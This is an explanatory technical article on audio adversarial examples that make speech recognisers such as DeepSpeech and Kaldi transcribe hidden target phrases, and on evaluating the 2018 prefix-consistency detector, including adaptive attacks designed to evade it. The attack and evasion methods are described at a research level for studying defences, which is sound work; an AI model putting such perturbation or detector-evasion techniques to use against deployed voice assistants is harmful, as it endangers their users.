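# Temporal-consistency checks for detecting audio adversarial examples

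## How speech recognition is fooled and how a detector is scored

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Phone assistants, smart speakers and dictation programs depend on it. Current systems use neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to examples. An attacker can make a speech recogniser write a sentence that no listener would hear in a recording by adding a faint signal to it. Let x be the original clip and f(x) the recogniser's transcript of it. The added signal is the perturbation, δ, and the text the attacker wants is the target phrase, t. The altered clip, x + δ, is an audio adversarial example, or adversarial audio for short.

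Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed detecting such clips by transcribing the first part of the audio alone and comparing the result with the start of the whole clip's transcript. This prefix check draws on a property of speech that they named temporal dependency. It might catch an attack because of how the recognisers of that time turned sound into letters.

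### From sound to letters

The main experiments of 2018 used a recogniser called DeepSpeech. Hannun, Case and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published the design in *Deep Speech* (2014). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, later built an open-source version that anyone could download and attack.

A speech recognition system receives a recording as a list of numbers, with 16,000 samples for each second of sound. Mozilla's system, as Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe it in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, cuts this list into 50 frames per second and converts each frame into a description of its frequencies. For each frame, a neural network then outputs a probability for every character: the letters a to z, the space, and a blank symbol, ε, which means "no new letter here".

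The early layers of the network handle each frame nearly on its own, with a few neighbouring frames for context. Then comes a recurrent layer, which carries information from frame to frame in two directions at once:

- the forward state at frame t depends on frame t and on the forward state at frame t − 1;
- the backward state at frame t depends on frame t and on the backward state at frame t + 1.

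The network adds the two states together before it computes the character probabilities. The probabilities at any frame therefore depend on the entire clip, including the sound after that frame. Changing or removing the last second of sound may change the letters for the first second. Engineers chose this design for accuracy. *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) states that there is no reason to ignore future context when a system transcribes whole utterances at once.

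The output at this point is a table with one row of probabilities per frame. DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC) to turn, for example, 200 rows into a sentence of perhaps 40 letters. CTC takes one character per frame, merges immediate repeats, then deletes the blanks, so the frame sequence a a b ε ε b, where ε is the blank, becomes "abb". Many frame sequences, or alignments, collapse to the same text. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its alignments, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

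Suppose a clip has two frames, and in each the network gives a probability of 0.6 to "a", 0.1 to "b" and 0.3 to the blank, ε. The text "a" can arise as a a, a ε or ε a, with probabilities 0.36, 0.18 and 0.18, which add up to 0.72 and give a loss of about 0.33. The text "b" likewise gets a total of only 0.07, for a loss of about 2.66. Engineers train a recogniser by adjusting the network until the loss of the correct text is low, while an attacker leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the audio until the wrong text has a low loss.

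The system must still search for the most probable text to produce a transcript. Greedy decoding takes the most probable character in every frame and collapses the result. Beam search keeps many candidate texts and picks the best at the end. In the design by Hannun and colleagues, a candidate's score also includes its probability under a language model, a statistical model of which word sequences are common. In one of their examples, the network alone produced "arther n tickets for the game", and adding the language model changed this to "are there any tickets for the game". Because the score covers the whole text, a later word can change which of two earlier words is chosen. Later sound can therefore affect earlier letters through both the backward layer and the decoder.

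Mozilla later removed the backward layer from DeepSpeech because it wanted a recogniser that could transcribe while a person was still talking. A network with a backward layer needs the whole recording before it can start, as Mozilla Hacks' *Streaming RNNs in TensorFlow* (September 2018) explains. According to a reply in the Mozilla forum thread *V 0.2.0 is based on deepspeech 2?*, version 0.2.0 no longer had a bidirectional layer. The name "DeepSpeech" therefore covers networks with and without a backward layer, a difference that matters when comparing the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole.

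Both have since been superseded. In the comparison of open models in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), the systems with the lowest average error rates join a Conformer, an audio network built from attention and convolution layers, to a decoder that writes the text, in some cases a large language model. Many others build on the audio half of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser. CTC is still used where speed matters. The best pure CTC model ranked only 34th for accuracy in that comparison, but *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes a Conformer with CTC that was the fastest system on the same leaderboard in September 2026.

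The newer systems remain open to attack. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a standard gradient attack to raise a small Whisper model's word error rate from about 5% on clean English speech to 61%. They aimed only to spoil the transcript, which is easier than forcing a chosen phrase. Still, a result about the prefix check on DeepSpeech needs a new test before it can be applied to these systems.

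### The attacks of 2018

Before 2018, attackers could make a recogniser transcribe strange synthetic noise as commands, or could shift a transcript towards a similar-sounding phrase. Carlini and Wagner showed that they could alter any recording so that the recogniser transcribed it as any phrase they chose. They assumed a white-box attacker, who has the network and all its parameters, and fed the altered file directly to the recogniser, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. They counted an attempt as a success only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly.

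Their attack searches for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t)

while the loudness of δ stays below a bound τ. The term ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared samples of the perturbation, so it penalises a loud one. CTC(x + δ, t) is the loss of the target phrase on the altered clip. The constant c sets how much the attacker cares about the phrase relative to quietness.

The attacker searches by gradient descent. At each step, the attacker runs the altered clip through the recogniser, computes how a tiny change in each audio sample would change the objective, and adjusts all the samples at once to lower it. This works because every stage from waveform to loss is differentiable, including the conversion to frequencies. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps.

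A second loop runs around the descent. The attacker starts with a large bound τ. Each time the recogniser outputs the target phrase, the attacker tightens the bound and resumes the search from the current clip, until the search finds no solution. In the original code, each success cuts the bound by 10%, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Ten successes would reduce it to about a third of its starting value.

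Carlini and Wagner tried the attack on 100 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings, with ten target phrases each, and it succeeded every time. Longer phrases needed somewhat louder perturbations, about 0.1 decibels per extra character. Erasing speech was easier than replacing it. They could make the recogniser output silence with a perturbation quieter than nearly all the others. They could also make it transcribe classical music as a sentence, though this took more distortion and computing.

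Two features of this attack matter for any detector. The tightening loop stops near the point where the attack would fail, so the finished clip fools the recogniser by only a small margin. The objective also scores only the transcript of the complete clip, not the transcripts of its parts.

Yang and colleagues also used two other attacks from 2018. One, *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), hid voice commands in songs. It altered the music until the frame-by-frame output of Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, matched the output Kaldi gives for the spoken command. Kaldi recognised all twelve commands when it received the files directly, and the success rate reached 96% when a loudspeaker played the songs to a phone.

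Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a much simpler model, which sorts one-second clips into single words such as "yes" and "stop". Their attack needed only the model's output scores, not its gradients. A genetic algorithm made noisy copies of a clip, then kept and recombined those that scored highest for the target word. The model output the target word in 87% of attempts.

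### Measuring errors, detection and distortion

Comparing two transcripts takes a measure of how much they differ. The word error rate (WER) is

(S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the substitutions, deletions and insertions in the shortest edit that turns one text into the other, and N is the number of words in the reference text. The character error rate (CER) is the same quantity counted in characters.

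In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the recogniser's transcript of one benign clip began "then good bye said the rats", while its transcript of the first half alone was "then good bye said the raps". One word of six differs, so the WER is 1/6, or about 0.17. One character of 27 differs, counting spaces, so the CER is about 0.04, less than a quarter of the WER. Both rates can exceed 1 if a transcript contains enough inserted words or characters.

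A detector of this kind gives every clip a score, with higher scores for more suspicious clips. Whoever deploys it must pick a threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign clips. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial clip scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half.

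Suppose two benign clips score 0 and 0.2 and two adversarial clips score 0.1 and 0.8. The adversarial clip scores higher in three of the four possible benign-adversarial pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.0. The AUC does not measure the false alarm rate at a particular threshold. It also depends on the attacks used to make the adversarial clips, so the same detector can have a different AUC when tested on different attacks.

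Distortion, the size of the perturbation, needs its own measure, since an attacker who may add unlimited noise can drown the original recording. The ℓ∞ distortion is the largest absolute value of any sample in δ. On 16-bit audio, whose samples span 65,536 integer values, an ℓ∞ of 100 means that no sample moved by more than 100 units. Carlini and Wagner preferred decibels relative to the clip:

20 · log₁₀(largest sample of δ) − 20 · log₁₀(largest sample of x)

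If the clip peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 100, the distortion is −40 dB. A more negative value means a quieter perturbation relative to the clip. Their attack averaged −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was roughly one thirty-fifth of the speech's peak. For 95% of their clips, the distortion fell between −15 and −45 dB. They compared the average to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking in it.

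Neither number measures audibility directly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge for decibels. A listener may notice a faint hiss in a pause and miss a louder one under speech. Different papers may also use different measures. Yuan and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares average power instead of peaks and is positive for a quiet perturbation.

### Attackers who know the detector

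A non-adaptive attack is designed without regard to the detector. An adaptive attack takes the detector into account, usually by adding whatever the detector measures to the objective, so that the attacker searches for a clip that both yields the target phrase and gets past the detector.

Carlini and Wagner found that a little random noise, too weak to disturb the transcripts of ordinary clips, was enough to make an adversarial clip lose its target phrase. They then repeated the attack with the noise included in the optimisation, and the new clips survived it with about 10 dB more distortion. Clips that survived MP3 compression needed about 15 dB more. The first clips were fragile because of how they were made, and an attacker could make them differently.

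A detector must therefore be judged by adaptive attacks. A high AUC against a non-adaptive attack shows that adversarial clips made before the detector existed have some detectable trait, but not that every adversarial clip must have it. Real attackers may not know which detector they face, and a non-adaptive result is some evidence that the detector will stop a careless one. But a security measure that works only while nobody examines it is weak, and the detectors discussed here are described in published papers. Tramèr and colleagues hold that stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defence is not hard, and they would keep such experiments in an appendix as a sanity check.

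A defence that survives an adaptive attack may still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested with such an attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nonetheless got past all thirteen of the published defences they examined, most of which had survived adaptive attacks by their own proposers. An attack can fail because the defence is strong, or because the attacker chose a poor objective, stopped the search too soon or made a programming error, and the success rate alone does not distinguish these cases. They consider it a warning sign when an adaptive attack does hardly better than a non-adaptive one, since knowledge of the defence should almost always help.

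## The 2018 proposal: compare the transcript of the first part with that of the whole

Yang and colleagues posted their paper in September 2018 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. Before the prefix check, they tried defences that other researchers had developed for images, and found that an attacker who knew about them could get past them.

### Defences borrowed from images

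An input transformation slightly alters every clip before the recogniser receives it, to try to destroy a faint perturbation while leaving the speech intact. Yang and colleagues tried four such transformations. Quantization rounds each audio sample to the nearest multiple of a number q. Smoothing replaces each sample with the average or median of its neighbours. Down-sampling halves the sampling rate to 8,000 samples per second and then reconstructs the signal. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary audio, rebuilds the clip piece by piece.

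Some of these worked well against attackers who did not account for them. Rounding to multiples of 256 cut the success rate of the genetic attack on single words from 84% to 2.1% and restored the original word in 63.8% of cases. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) gives this recovery rate as the group's best result. Whole sentences were harder to recover. On adversarial clips made from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the same rounding lowered the WER against the true words from 103% to 29%. On Common Voice, it lowered the WER only from 96% to 71% and raised that of benign clips from 27.5% to 43%. The autoencoder did worst, raising the WER of benign LibriSpeech clips from 3% to 30% and leaving that of the adversarial clips at 99%.

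Yang and colleagues then attacked the three simpler transformations with full knowledge of them. To beat rounding, the attacker searches only among perturbations whose samples are all multiples of q, because rounding leaves such a perturbation unchanged. Averaging and down-sampling are differentiable, so the attacker can use the usual gradient descent. For median smoothing, the attacker passes the gradient back to the sample that was the median. These attacks succeeded on 90% to 100% of the clips.

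They did so with louder distortion, which on LibriSpeech rose from −36 dB to about −24 dB for median smoothing, −21 dB for down-sampling and −11 dB for rounding. At −11 dB, the distortion's peak is roughly 18 times higher than at −36 dB, and louder than in nearly all of Carlini and Wagner's clips. Rounding therefore made the attacker's work harder but did not stop the attack.

Pin-Yu Chen, one of the four authors, told TechTalks (*Protecting AI models against audio adversarial attacks*, 2019) that an attacker who knows about an input transformation can easily design around it, so the group looked for a defence that used something specific to audio. The argument is only half convincing, because an attacker can also read about a property of speech. Whether that property is harder to imitate than a rounding rule has to be tested.

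Rajaratnam and colleagues had meanwhile also used transformations to detect attacks. They ran a single-word classifier on a clip before and after compressing it, and flagged the clip if the predicted word changed. With Speex, a format for internet phone calls, this caught 88.5% of the genetic attack's clips. The method works well when the transformation disturbs adversarial clips much more than benign ones. The prefix check follows the same principle, but it cuts off the end of the clip instead of compressing it.

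### The algorithm

For a clip x of n samples and a recogniser f, the check has six steps:

1. Choose a cut ratio k between 0 and 1, and take the first k·n samples of x.
2. Transcribe this first part. Call the result S_k.
3. Transcribe the whole clip to get f(x).
4. Count the characters in S_k and keep the same number from the start of f(x). Call this S_{whole,k}.
5. Measure how much S_k and S_{whole,k} disagree.
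6. Raise an alarm if the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

Step 4 matches the texts by length because people do not speak at an even pace. In the clip about the rats, the whole transcript has 46 characters, and 27 of them come from the first half of the audio. If step 4 had instead taken half of the whole transcript, the text would have ended after "said the", and the comparison would have counted the last word of S_k as an error even though the recogniser transcribed it in both passes.

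Most experiments used k = 1/2. Yang and colleagues also tried larger fractions up to 5/6, and a version that draws k at random between 0.2 and 0.8 for each clip. They report only the AUC for Carlini and Wagner's attack, so anyone deploying the check would have to choose a threshold from benign recordings.

The 2018 proposal compares the two texts using the WER, the CER and the longest common prefix (LCP). The WER and CER take S_{whole,k} as the reference text. The LCP is the number of characters from the start of both texts up to the first difference. A high error rate or a low LCP indicates an adversarial clip. The LCP is much more sensitive to early errors. If the recogniser gets only the first letter wrong, the CER counts one error, but the LCP is zero.

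The program differs from this description in a few details. Tramèr and colleagues, who obtained the source code from Yang and colleagues, found that it deletes all spaces before computing the character edit distance. The CER therefore ignores word boundaries and treats "goodbye" and "good bye" as identical, although the difference would be two errors under the WER. For the WER, the code that Yang and colleagues released compares equal numbers of words rather than characters, which avoids cutting a word in two.

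The released code also counts the LCP in words and divides it by the number of words in the longer text, which is normally the whole transcript. If the first half of a ten-word clip yields six words, all correct, the score is therefore 0.6 rather than 1. The more words the second half contains, the lower the score, even when the two transcripts agree perfectly up to the cut. This may be one reason the LCP separated the clips less well than the two error rates did.

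### A worked example

In the benign clip about the rats, "raps" for "rats" is one wrong letter out of 22, not counting spaces, so the CER is about 0.05.

Yang and colleagues print an adversarial clip beside it, with the target phrase "hey google". The transcript of the whole clip is exactly that phrase, but the transcript of the first half alone is "he is". This has five characters, so the comparison uses the first five characters of "hey google", which are "hey g". Without spaces, "heis" and "heyg" differ in the last two of their four letters, so the CER is 2/4, or 0.5.

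The same arithmetic for their two longer target phrases, "this is an adversarial example" and "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", gives similar values:

| Clip | Transcript of the first half | Start of the whole transcript | Letter errors | CER | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | then good bye said the raps | then good bye said the rats | 1 of 22 | 0.05 | 1 of 6 |
| Short target | he is | hey g | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 2 of 2 |
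| Medium target | thes on adequate | this is an advers | 10 of 14 | 0.71 | 3 of 3 |
| Long target | he goes cancer | hey google ple | 8 of 12 | 0.67 | 3 of 3 |

Any CER threshold between 0.05 and 0.5 would sort these four clips correctly. But they are hand-picked illustrations, and a wider test needs many clips of each kind.

Given only the first half of an adversarial clip, the recogniser outputs a garbled version of the target phrase rather than what the speaker said. For example, "he goes cancer" resembles "hey google please cancel", and "thes on adequate" resembles "this is an adversarial". The perturbation in the first half evidently still pushes the output towards the target, but not quite far enough to produce it.

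### The hypothesis behind it

Yang and colleagues expected a recogniser to transcribe a passage of ordinary speech in nearly the same way whether or not more speech follows. An attacker shapes the perturbation so that the recogniser outputs a target phrase for the whole clip. Yang and colleagues reasoned that such a perturbation "may fail to preserve the temporal information" of the original recording, in which case the first part of the clip, transcribed alone, would no longer yield the first part of the target phrase. Chen told TechTalks that an attacker seems to have to modify the entire sequence to change a transcript, because the recogniser takes into account the sound before and after every part.

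The expectation about attacks is plausible for those of 2018. Carlini and Wagner's objective does not score partial transcripts, so it does nothing to make the first half transcribe correctly on its own. But their choice of objective does not imply that a clip with consistent parts is impossible, or even difficult, to make. The damaged target phrases could also have other explanations, such as the small margin by which Carlini and Wagner's finished clips succeed.

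Yang and colleagues use "temporal dependency" to mean the correlation between neighbouring stretches of a waveform, which recurrent networks exploit. The name can mislead, because the check measures whether the early text stays the same once the later sound is removed, rather than this correlation. The check works best when the words before the cut depend little on the sound after it, because otherwise the early text would often change for benign clips too.

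An earlier 2018 paper by the same four authors proposed a related check, which cut a clip in two, transcribed the parts separately, joined the texts and compared the result with the transcript of the whole. Zeng, Su and colleagues describe this version in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* and report that its designers admitted an attacker can put the whole malicious command into one of the two parts. Comparing only the first part may not remove this weakness. If a clip contains untouched speech up to the cut and a hidden command after it, the two transcripts should agree up to the cut. However, the attacker would have to accept some ordinary words before the command, and a randomly placed cut might still fall inside the command.

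Bo Li and Dawn Song, two of the four, also worked on the other design, which is for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. The check, described in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018), picks two overlapping patches of a picture at random, segments each separately, and compares the labels where they overlap. It repeats this for up to 50 pairs and averages the agreement. The two patches get nearly the same labels in benign pictures but conflicting labels in adversarial ones, because the surroundings of each pixel have changed and the perturbation loses some of its effect.

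The reasoning is the same as for audio, and the shared authors make a direct influence likely, though the audio paper does not claim one. It mentions spatial consistency in segmentation as a precedent, but cites a 1999 paper on object recognition for this. The designs also differ in what an informed attacker can predict. The check by Xiao and colleagues relies on picking patches at random, whereas the basic prefix check always cuts in the same place.

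### What the check costs, and when benign speech fails it

The check only requires a second transcription. With k = 1/2, the second pass covers half the audio, so the recogniser does roughly one and a half times the work. The check needs no retraining, no adversarial clips and no access to the network beyond its text output. By contrast, Yang and colleagues could not build an autoencoder for the CommanderSong attack because the necessary training data were not public. However, the check can only flag a clip as adversarial, whereas the image-style transformations were meant to recover what the speaker said.

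Zeng and colleagues compared the transcripts that different recognisers produce for the same clip, which takes more computation. One of their false alarms arose because DeepSpeech output "seventeen seventeen" where Google's recogniser output "1717". Using one recogniser twice avoids most such differences in style, and a mistake does no harm as long as it occurs both times. In another example from Yang and colleagues, the recogniser outputs "and he leaned against the wa" for the first half of a benign clip, and the transcript of the whole clip begins with the same words, including the broken last one, so the disagreement is zero.

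Benign clips fail when the two passes produce different text, which is most likely to happen at the cut. The cut may fall in the middle of a word. Even when it falls just after one, the recogniser no longer has the following sound, which would have helped it choose the word's last letters. The transcription of "rats" as "raps" looks like an error of this kind. Sometimes the cut causes no error. On their project page, Yang and colleagues give a clip that is transcribed as "and then what happens then" in full and "and then" for the first half. An error at the cut also affects the comparison less when more text precedes it, which favours a large k. But the two recordings become more alike as k approaches 1, and at k = 1 they are identical, so the check can detect nothing.

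Noise is a second likely source of disagreement between the two transcripts. When the recogniser scores two letters almost equally, a small change in context can change which one it outputs. Without a language model, DeepSpeech got 12% of the words wrong on the clean LibriSpeech clips and 38% on the Common Voice clips, so the transcripts should disagree more on Common Voice. Yang and colleagues nevertheless obtained nearly equal detection scores on both. Either the recogniser tends to make the same mistakes in both passes, or samples of 50 clips are too small to show the difference.

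Very short clips are the hardest case. One wrong letter in 22 gives a CER of 0.05, but one in four gives 0.25, halfway to the score of the "hey google" attack. If a clip opens with a long silence, the first part may yield no text, which makes the denominator of the error rates zero. The released code does not handle this case. Yang and colleagues left one-second, single-word clips out of their tests of the check because, they said, temporal dependency is not obvious in a single command. Many of the things people say to a phone or smart speaker are only a few words long, so the check has little text to compare in a setting where a hidden command could do real damage.

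## First results, 2018–2019: attacks that ignored the check

Yang and colleagues first tested the prefix check on adversarial clips that were not designed to evade it, and the check distinguished them well from ordinary speech. Tramèr and colleagues got past the check in 2020, and *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on another audio defence, describes it as ineffective on that evidence. But other researchers took the check seriously because of the early scores, which also show how the attacks of 2018 behaved when someone removed the end of a clip.

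### The test

The main test used 50 clips from LibriSpeech, averaging 4.3 seconds, and 50 from Common Voice, averaging 4.0 seconds. The Common Voice clips came from the set that Carlini and Wagner had released with their attack. Yang and colleagues ran that attack on the version of DeepSpeech with a backward layer and beam search, using the short, medium and long target phrases from the worked example.

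The published results include one score per collection, not one per phrase, so they do not show whether the check handles short commands as well as long ones. It may work less well on short ones, because half of "hey google" yields only one or two words. The WER can then take only a few values, and a single word that matches by chance moves a clip from highly suspicious to unremarkable.

The scoring script that Yang and colleagues released loads 50 benign LibriSpeech files and 50 adversarial ones with matching file numbers. If each pair is a recording and its altered version, as the file names suggest, differences in speaker, length or background noise cannot explain the result.

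For the second pass, the script also gives the recogniser the whole clip with a shorter stated length, instead of cutting the audio. DeepSpeech's early layers use a few neighbouring frames, so the output for the last frames before the cutoff may still depend slightly on the sound after it. A deployed check that cut the audio might therefore produce slightly more errors at the cutoff, including in benign speech.

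For the second attack, CommanderSong, Yuan and colleagues supplied 25 of their altered songs, which Yang and colleagues ran through Kaldi.

These tests did not include the third attack, the genetic one on single words. One-second commands lack obvious temporal dependency. More fundamentally, the model under attack outputs one of ten labels, so its output has no beginning to compare.

### The scores

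With k = 1/2, Yang and colleagues obtained these AUCs against Carlini and Wagner's attack:

| Detector | LibriSpeech | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix check, WER | 0.930 | 0.936 |
| Prefix check, CER | 0.933 | 0.916 |
| Prefix check, longest common prefix | 0.806 | 0.859 |
| Trained LSTM classifier | 0.645 | 0.712 |

Fifty benign and fifty adversarial clips form 2,500 pairs, so an AUC of 0.930 corresponds to about 2,325 pairs in the right order.

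The last row is a baseline. Yang and colleagues trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a recurrent network that can retain information over many steps, to tell benign from adversarial audio directly. It had a single layer of 64 units and did only somewhat better than chance, while the prefix check did much better without any training. This favours the check, but the baseline is weak. If the network learned from a collection of about this size, it had very few examples for learning a faint signal.

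A stronger baseline would have been the same test with rounding in place of the cut, similar to the detector of Rajaratnam and colleagues. Yang and colleagues already had the rounded clips but report no AUC for such a detector on whole sentences. Their scores therefore don't show whether cutting a clip exposes attacks better than altering it in some other way.

The CommanderSong result raises the same doubt. The prefix check flagged all 25 altered songs, but so did a separate test that rounded the samples to multiples of 256. Yuan and colleagues had already reported a detection rate of 91% with their own defences. More seriously, Yang and colleagues give no results for the unmodified songs, so their result cannot distinguish the prefix check from a detector that flags all music. Singing over instruments is hard for a recogniser built for speech, and its transcript of the first half of an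 ordinary song may well change when the second half is removed.

Yang and colleagues also varied the cut ratio. Their values for k = 1/2 match the LibriSpeech scores above, so the sweep presumably used the same clips. The second column here is the amount of sound that each ratio removes from a clip of average length:

| k | Sound removed | WER | CER | Longest common prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
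| 1/2 | 2.1 s | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.806 |
| 2/3 | 1.4 s | 0.930 | 0.948 | 0.826 |
| 3/4 | 1.1 s | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.839 |
| 4/5 | 0.9 s | 0.955 | 0.969 | 0.880 |
| 5/6 | 0.7 s | 0.941 | 0.962 | 0.858 |

The scores rise a little as the first part gets longer, which fits the earlier point that one error at the cut matters less when more text precedes it. More surprisingly, the check still works when it removes less than a second of sound. At k = 5/6, the recogniser still receives five sixths of the perturbation, yet its text often differs from the start of the target phrase. Evidently, either the target phrase depended on the very end of the clip, or it had so little margin that any disturbance would change it. The sweep does not distinguish between these explanations.

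The best value, 0.969, calls for some caution because it is the highest of 15 scores computed on the same clips. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list trying several settings on the test data and reporting the best one as a common error in their field, because that result will tend to be worse on new data. They recommend choosing the setting on separate data. Yang and colleagues' own conclusion, that the results did not vary much with k, is safer.

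### How many alarms would be false

AUC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, so an AUC of 0.93 does not mean the detector is right 93% of the time.

Detectors with the same AUC can have very different false-alarm rates. Suppose detector A scores 93% of adversarial clips above every benign clip and the other 7% below every benign clip. Its AUC is 0.93, and with the right threshold it catches 93% of attacks with no false alarms. Now suppose detector B scores 7% of benign clips above every adversarial clip and the other 93% below every adversarial clip. Its AUC is also 0.93, but it cannot catch any attacks without flagging at least 7% of benign clips.

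The difference matters most when attacks are rare. Let p be the share of clips that are adversarial, d the share of those that the detector catches, and a the share of benign clips that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a)

Suppose the detector catches 80% of attacks (d) and flags 10% of benign clips (a). Yang and colleagues measured neither number, but these values are roughly what an AUC of 0.93 implies if benign and adversarial scores follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that one clip in 1,000 is adversarial, which is surely far more than a household speaker would receive. Among 100,000 clips, the detector would then catch 80 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,990 of the 99,900 benign clips. Fewer than 1% of its 10,070 alarms would be real.

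For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the detector could flag only about 0.08% of benign clips, or one in 1,250. A test with 50 benign clips is too small to establish a false-alarm rate that low. Each clip is 2% of the sample, and even if a threshold raised no false alarms on the 50, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

This is an old problem in computer security. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revives an argument that Stefan Axelsson made in 2000 about network intrusion detectors. On a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a detector that raised false alarms on 0.37% of packets would produce about 443,000 an hour, while an analyst can examine about 12. Arp and colleagues make the same point with artificial data containing one attack per hundred harmless cases. The ROC curve, from which the AUC is computed,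 looks excellent, but so many of the alarms are false that the detector would be impractical for many security uses.

Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. For this reason, *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a review of a different kind of intrusion detector, sets no universally acceptable rate. Paying an analyst to listen to 10,070 voice clips would not be worthwhile, but a smart speaker could respond to an alarm by asking its owner to confirm the request. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, someone who makes 20 requests a day would have to confirm about two of them needlessly. That would be a nuisance for playing music but perhaps acceptable for unlocking a door. The prefix check might have been useful for prompting such confirmations, but its proposers did not report the false-alarm rates needed to judge this.

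### Small samples, short clips, two recognisers

With 50 clips on each side, the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.93 is about 0.88 to 0.98, using a standard approximation. Sampling error could easily explain the gaps between the WER and the CER and between the two collections, but the gap between the prefix check and the LSTM is far too large for that. The CommanderSong result is also imprecise, since 25 detections out of 25 are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 89%.

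The interval accounts only for sampling variation within one kind of recording. All the sentence clips were short English utterances, mostly a few seconds long, and the attacker's file went directly into the recogniser. Longer recordings, which the published scores do not cover, could shift the scores in either direction. They contain more text before the cut, so a word broken at the cut would matter less in a benign clip, but they also give an attacker more room to place a short command away from the cut.

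The first results also cover few recognisers. DeepSpeech and Kaldi were each tested against a different attack, so the results cannot separate the effect of the recogniser from that of the attack. This matters because the version of DeepSpeech tested had a backward layer. On a recogniser without one, removing the end might disturb an adversarial clip much less, so the same check could score worse against the same attack.

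The results establish only that clips made with the leading attack of 2018 had a weakness that the prefix check could find in two collections of speech. An attacker who reused that attack unchanged would have run a real risk of detection.

### How the result was received

Yang and colleagues presented their paper as a poster at ICLR. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2019) announced it as one of its own papers and reprinted the abstract, which describes the check as resistant to the adaptive attacks in the paper's experiments.

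Pin-Yu Chen told TechTalks in April 2019 that temporal dependency "does a good job of protecting against all these types of attacks", a stronger claim than the group's tests supported. The article's list of attacks includes those made with genetic algorithms, but the group had not tested the check on the genetic attack. The paper's conclusion could mislead readers in the same way. It credits temporal dependency with characterising adversarial examples from three attacks, although the group tested the prefix check on only two.

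Chen also said that the check was designed for white-box attacks and was therefore resilient to weaker, black-box ones. However, the attacker behind the AUC of 0.93 knew everything about the recogniser but took no account of the detector, so the attack was white-box only with respect to the recogniser. A detector that catches a powerful attack may also miss a weaker one. The prefix check responds to a trait of the finished clip, and an attacker with less knowledge may use a method that does not leave this trait. Chen added that the group had tried and failed to break its own defence, a claim that rests on separate experiments with informed attackers.

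In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (October 2019), Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues wrote that the prefix check "has shown excellent results" against traditional attacks. They called it the only method designed specifically to detect adversarial audio, although Rajaratnam and colleagues had published a detector in the same month as the prefix check, and Zeng and colleagues had published theirs in December 2018. Abdullah and colleagues chose the check as the defence to test their own black-box attack against, and it detected the attack no better than guessing.

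## The authors' own attacks on the check, 2018–2019

Pin-Yu Chen told TechTalks that his group could not break its own defence, a claim based on three attacks that Yang and colleagues designed with knowledge of the check. The segment attack changes only the first part of a clip. The concatenation attack changes the two parts separately and then joins them. The combination attack uses a single perturbation intended to produce the desired text for both the first part and the whole clip. The first two attacks failed, but the combination attack reduced the check's performance to near chance when the attacker had prepared for the one cut the defender used.

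### Changing only the first part

In the segment attack, the attacker knows the cut ratio k and runs Carlini and Wagner's search, but alters only the samples before the cut. Confining the perturbation to the first part was meant to make the recogniser output the same text for that part whether or not the rest of the clip followed.

The attack rarely got that far. It succeeded on 2% of the 50 clips from LibriSpeech and 2% of the 50 from Common Voice, which is one clip in each collection. Yang and colleagues print two failures on a recording that the recogniser normally transcribes as "and he leaned against the wa lost in reveriey":

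| Target phrase | Transcript of the whole clip | Transcript of the first half |
|---|---|---|
| this is an adversarial example | this is an adversarial losin ver | this is a agamsa |
| okay google please cancel my medical appointment | okay google please cancel my medcalosinver | okay go please |

The endings explain most of the failure. Both "losin ver" and the tail of "medcalosinver" are remnants of "lost in reverie", which the speaker still says in the untouched half. For the attack to succeed, the recogniser would have had to transcribe none of those words. Apart from a few frames next to the cut, a perturbation before the cut can affect the frames after it only through the forward states of the recurrent layer, and that influence was too weak to suppress clear speech.

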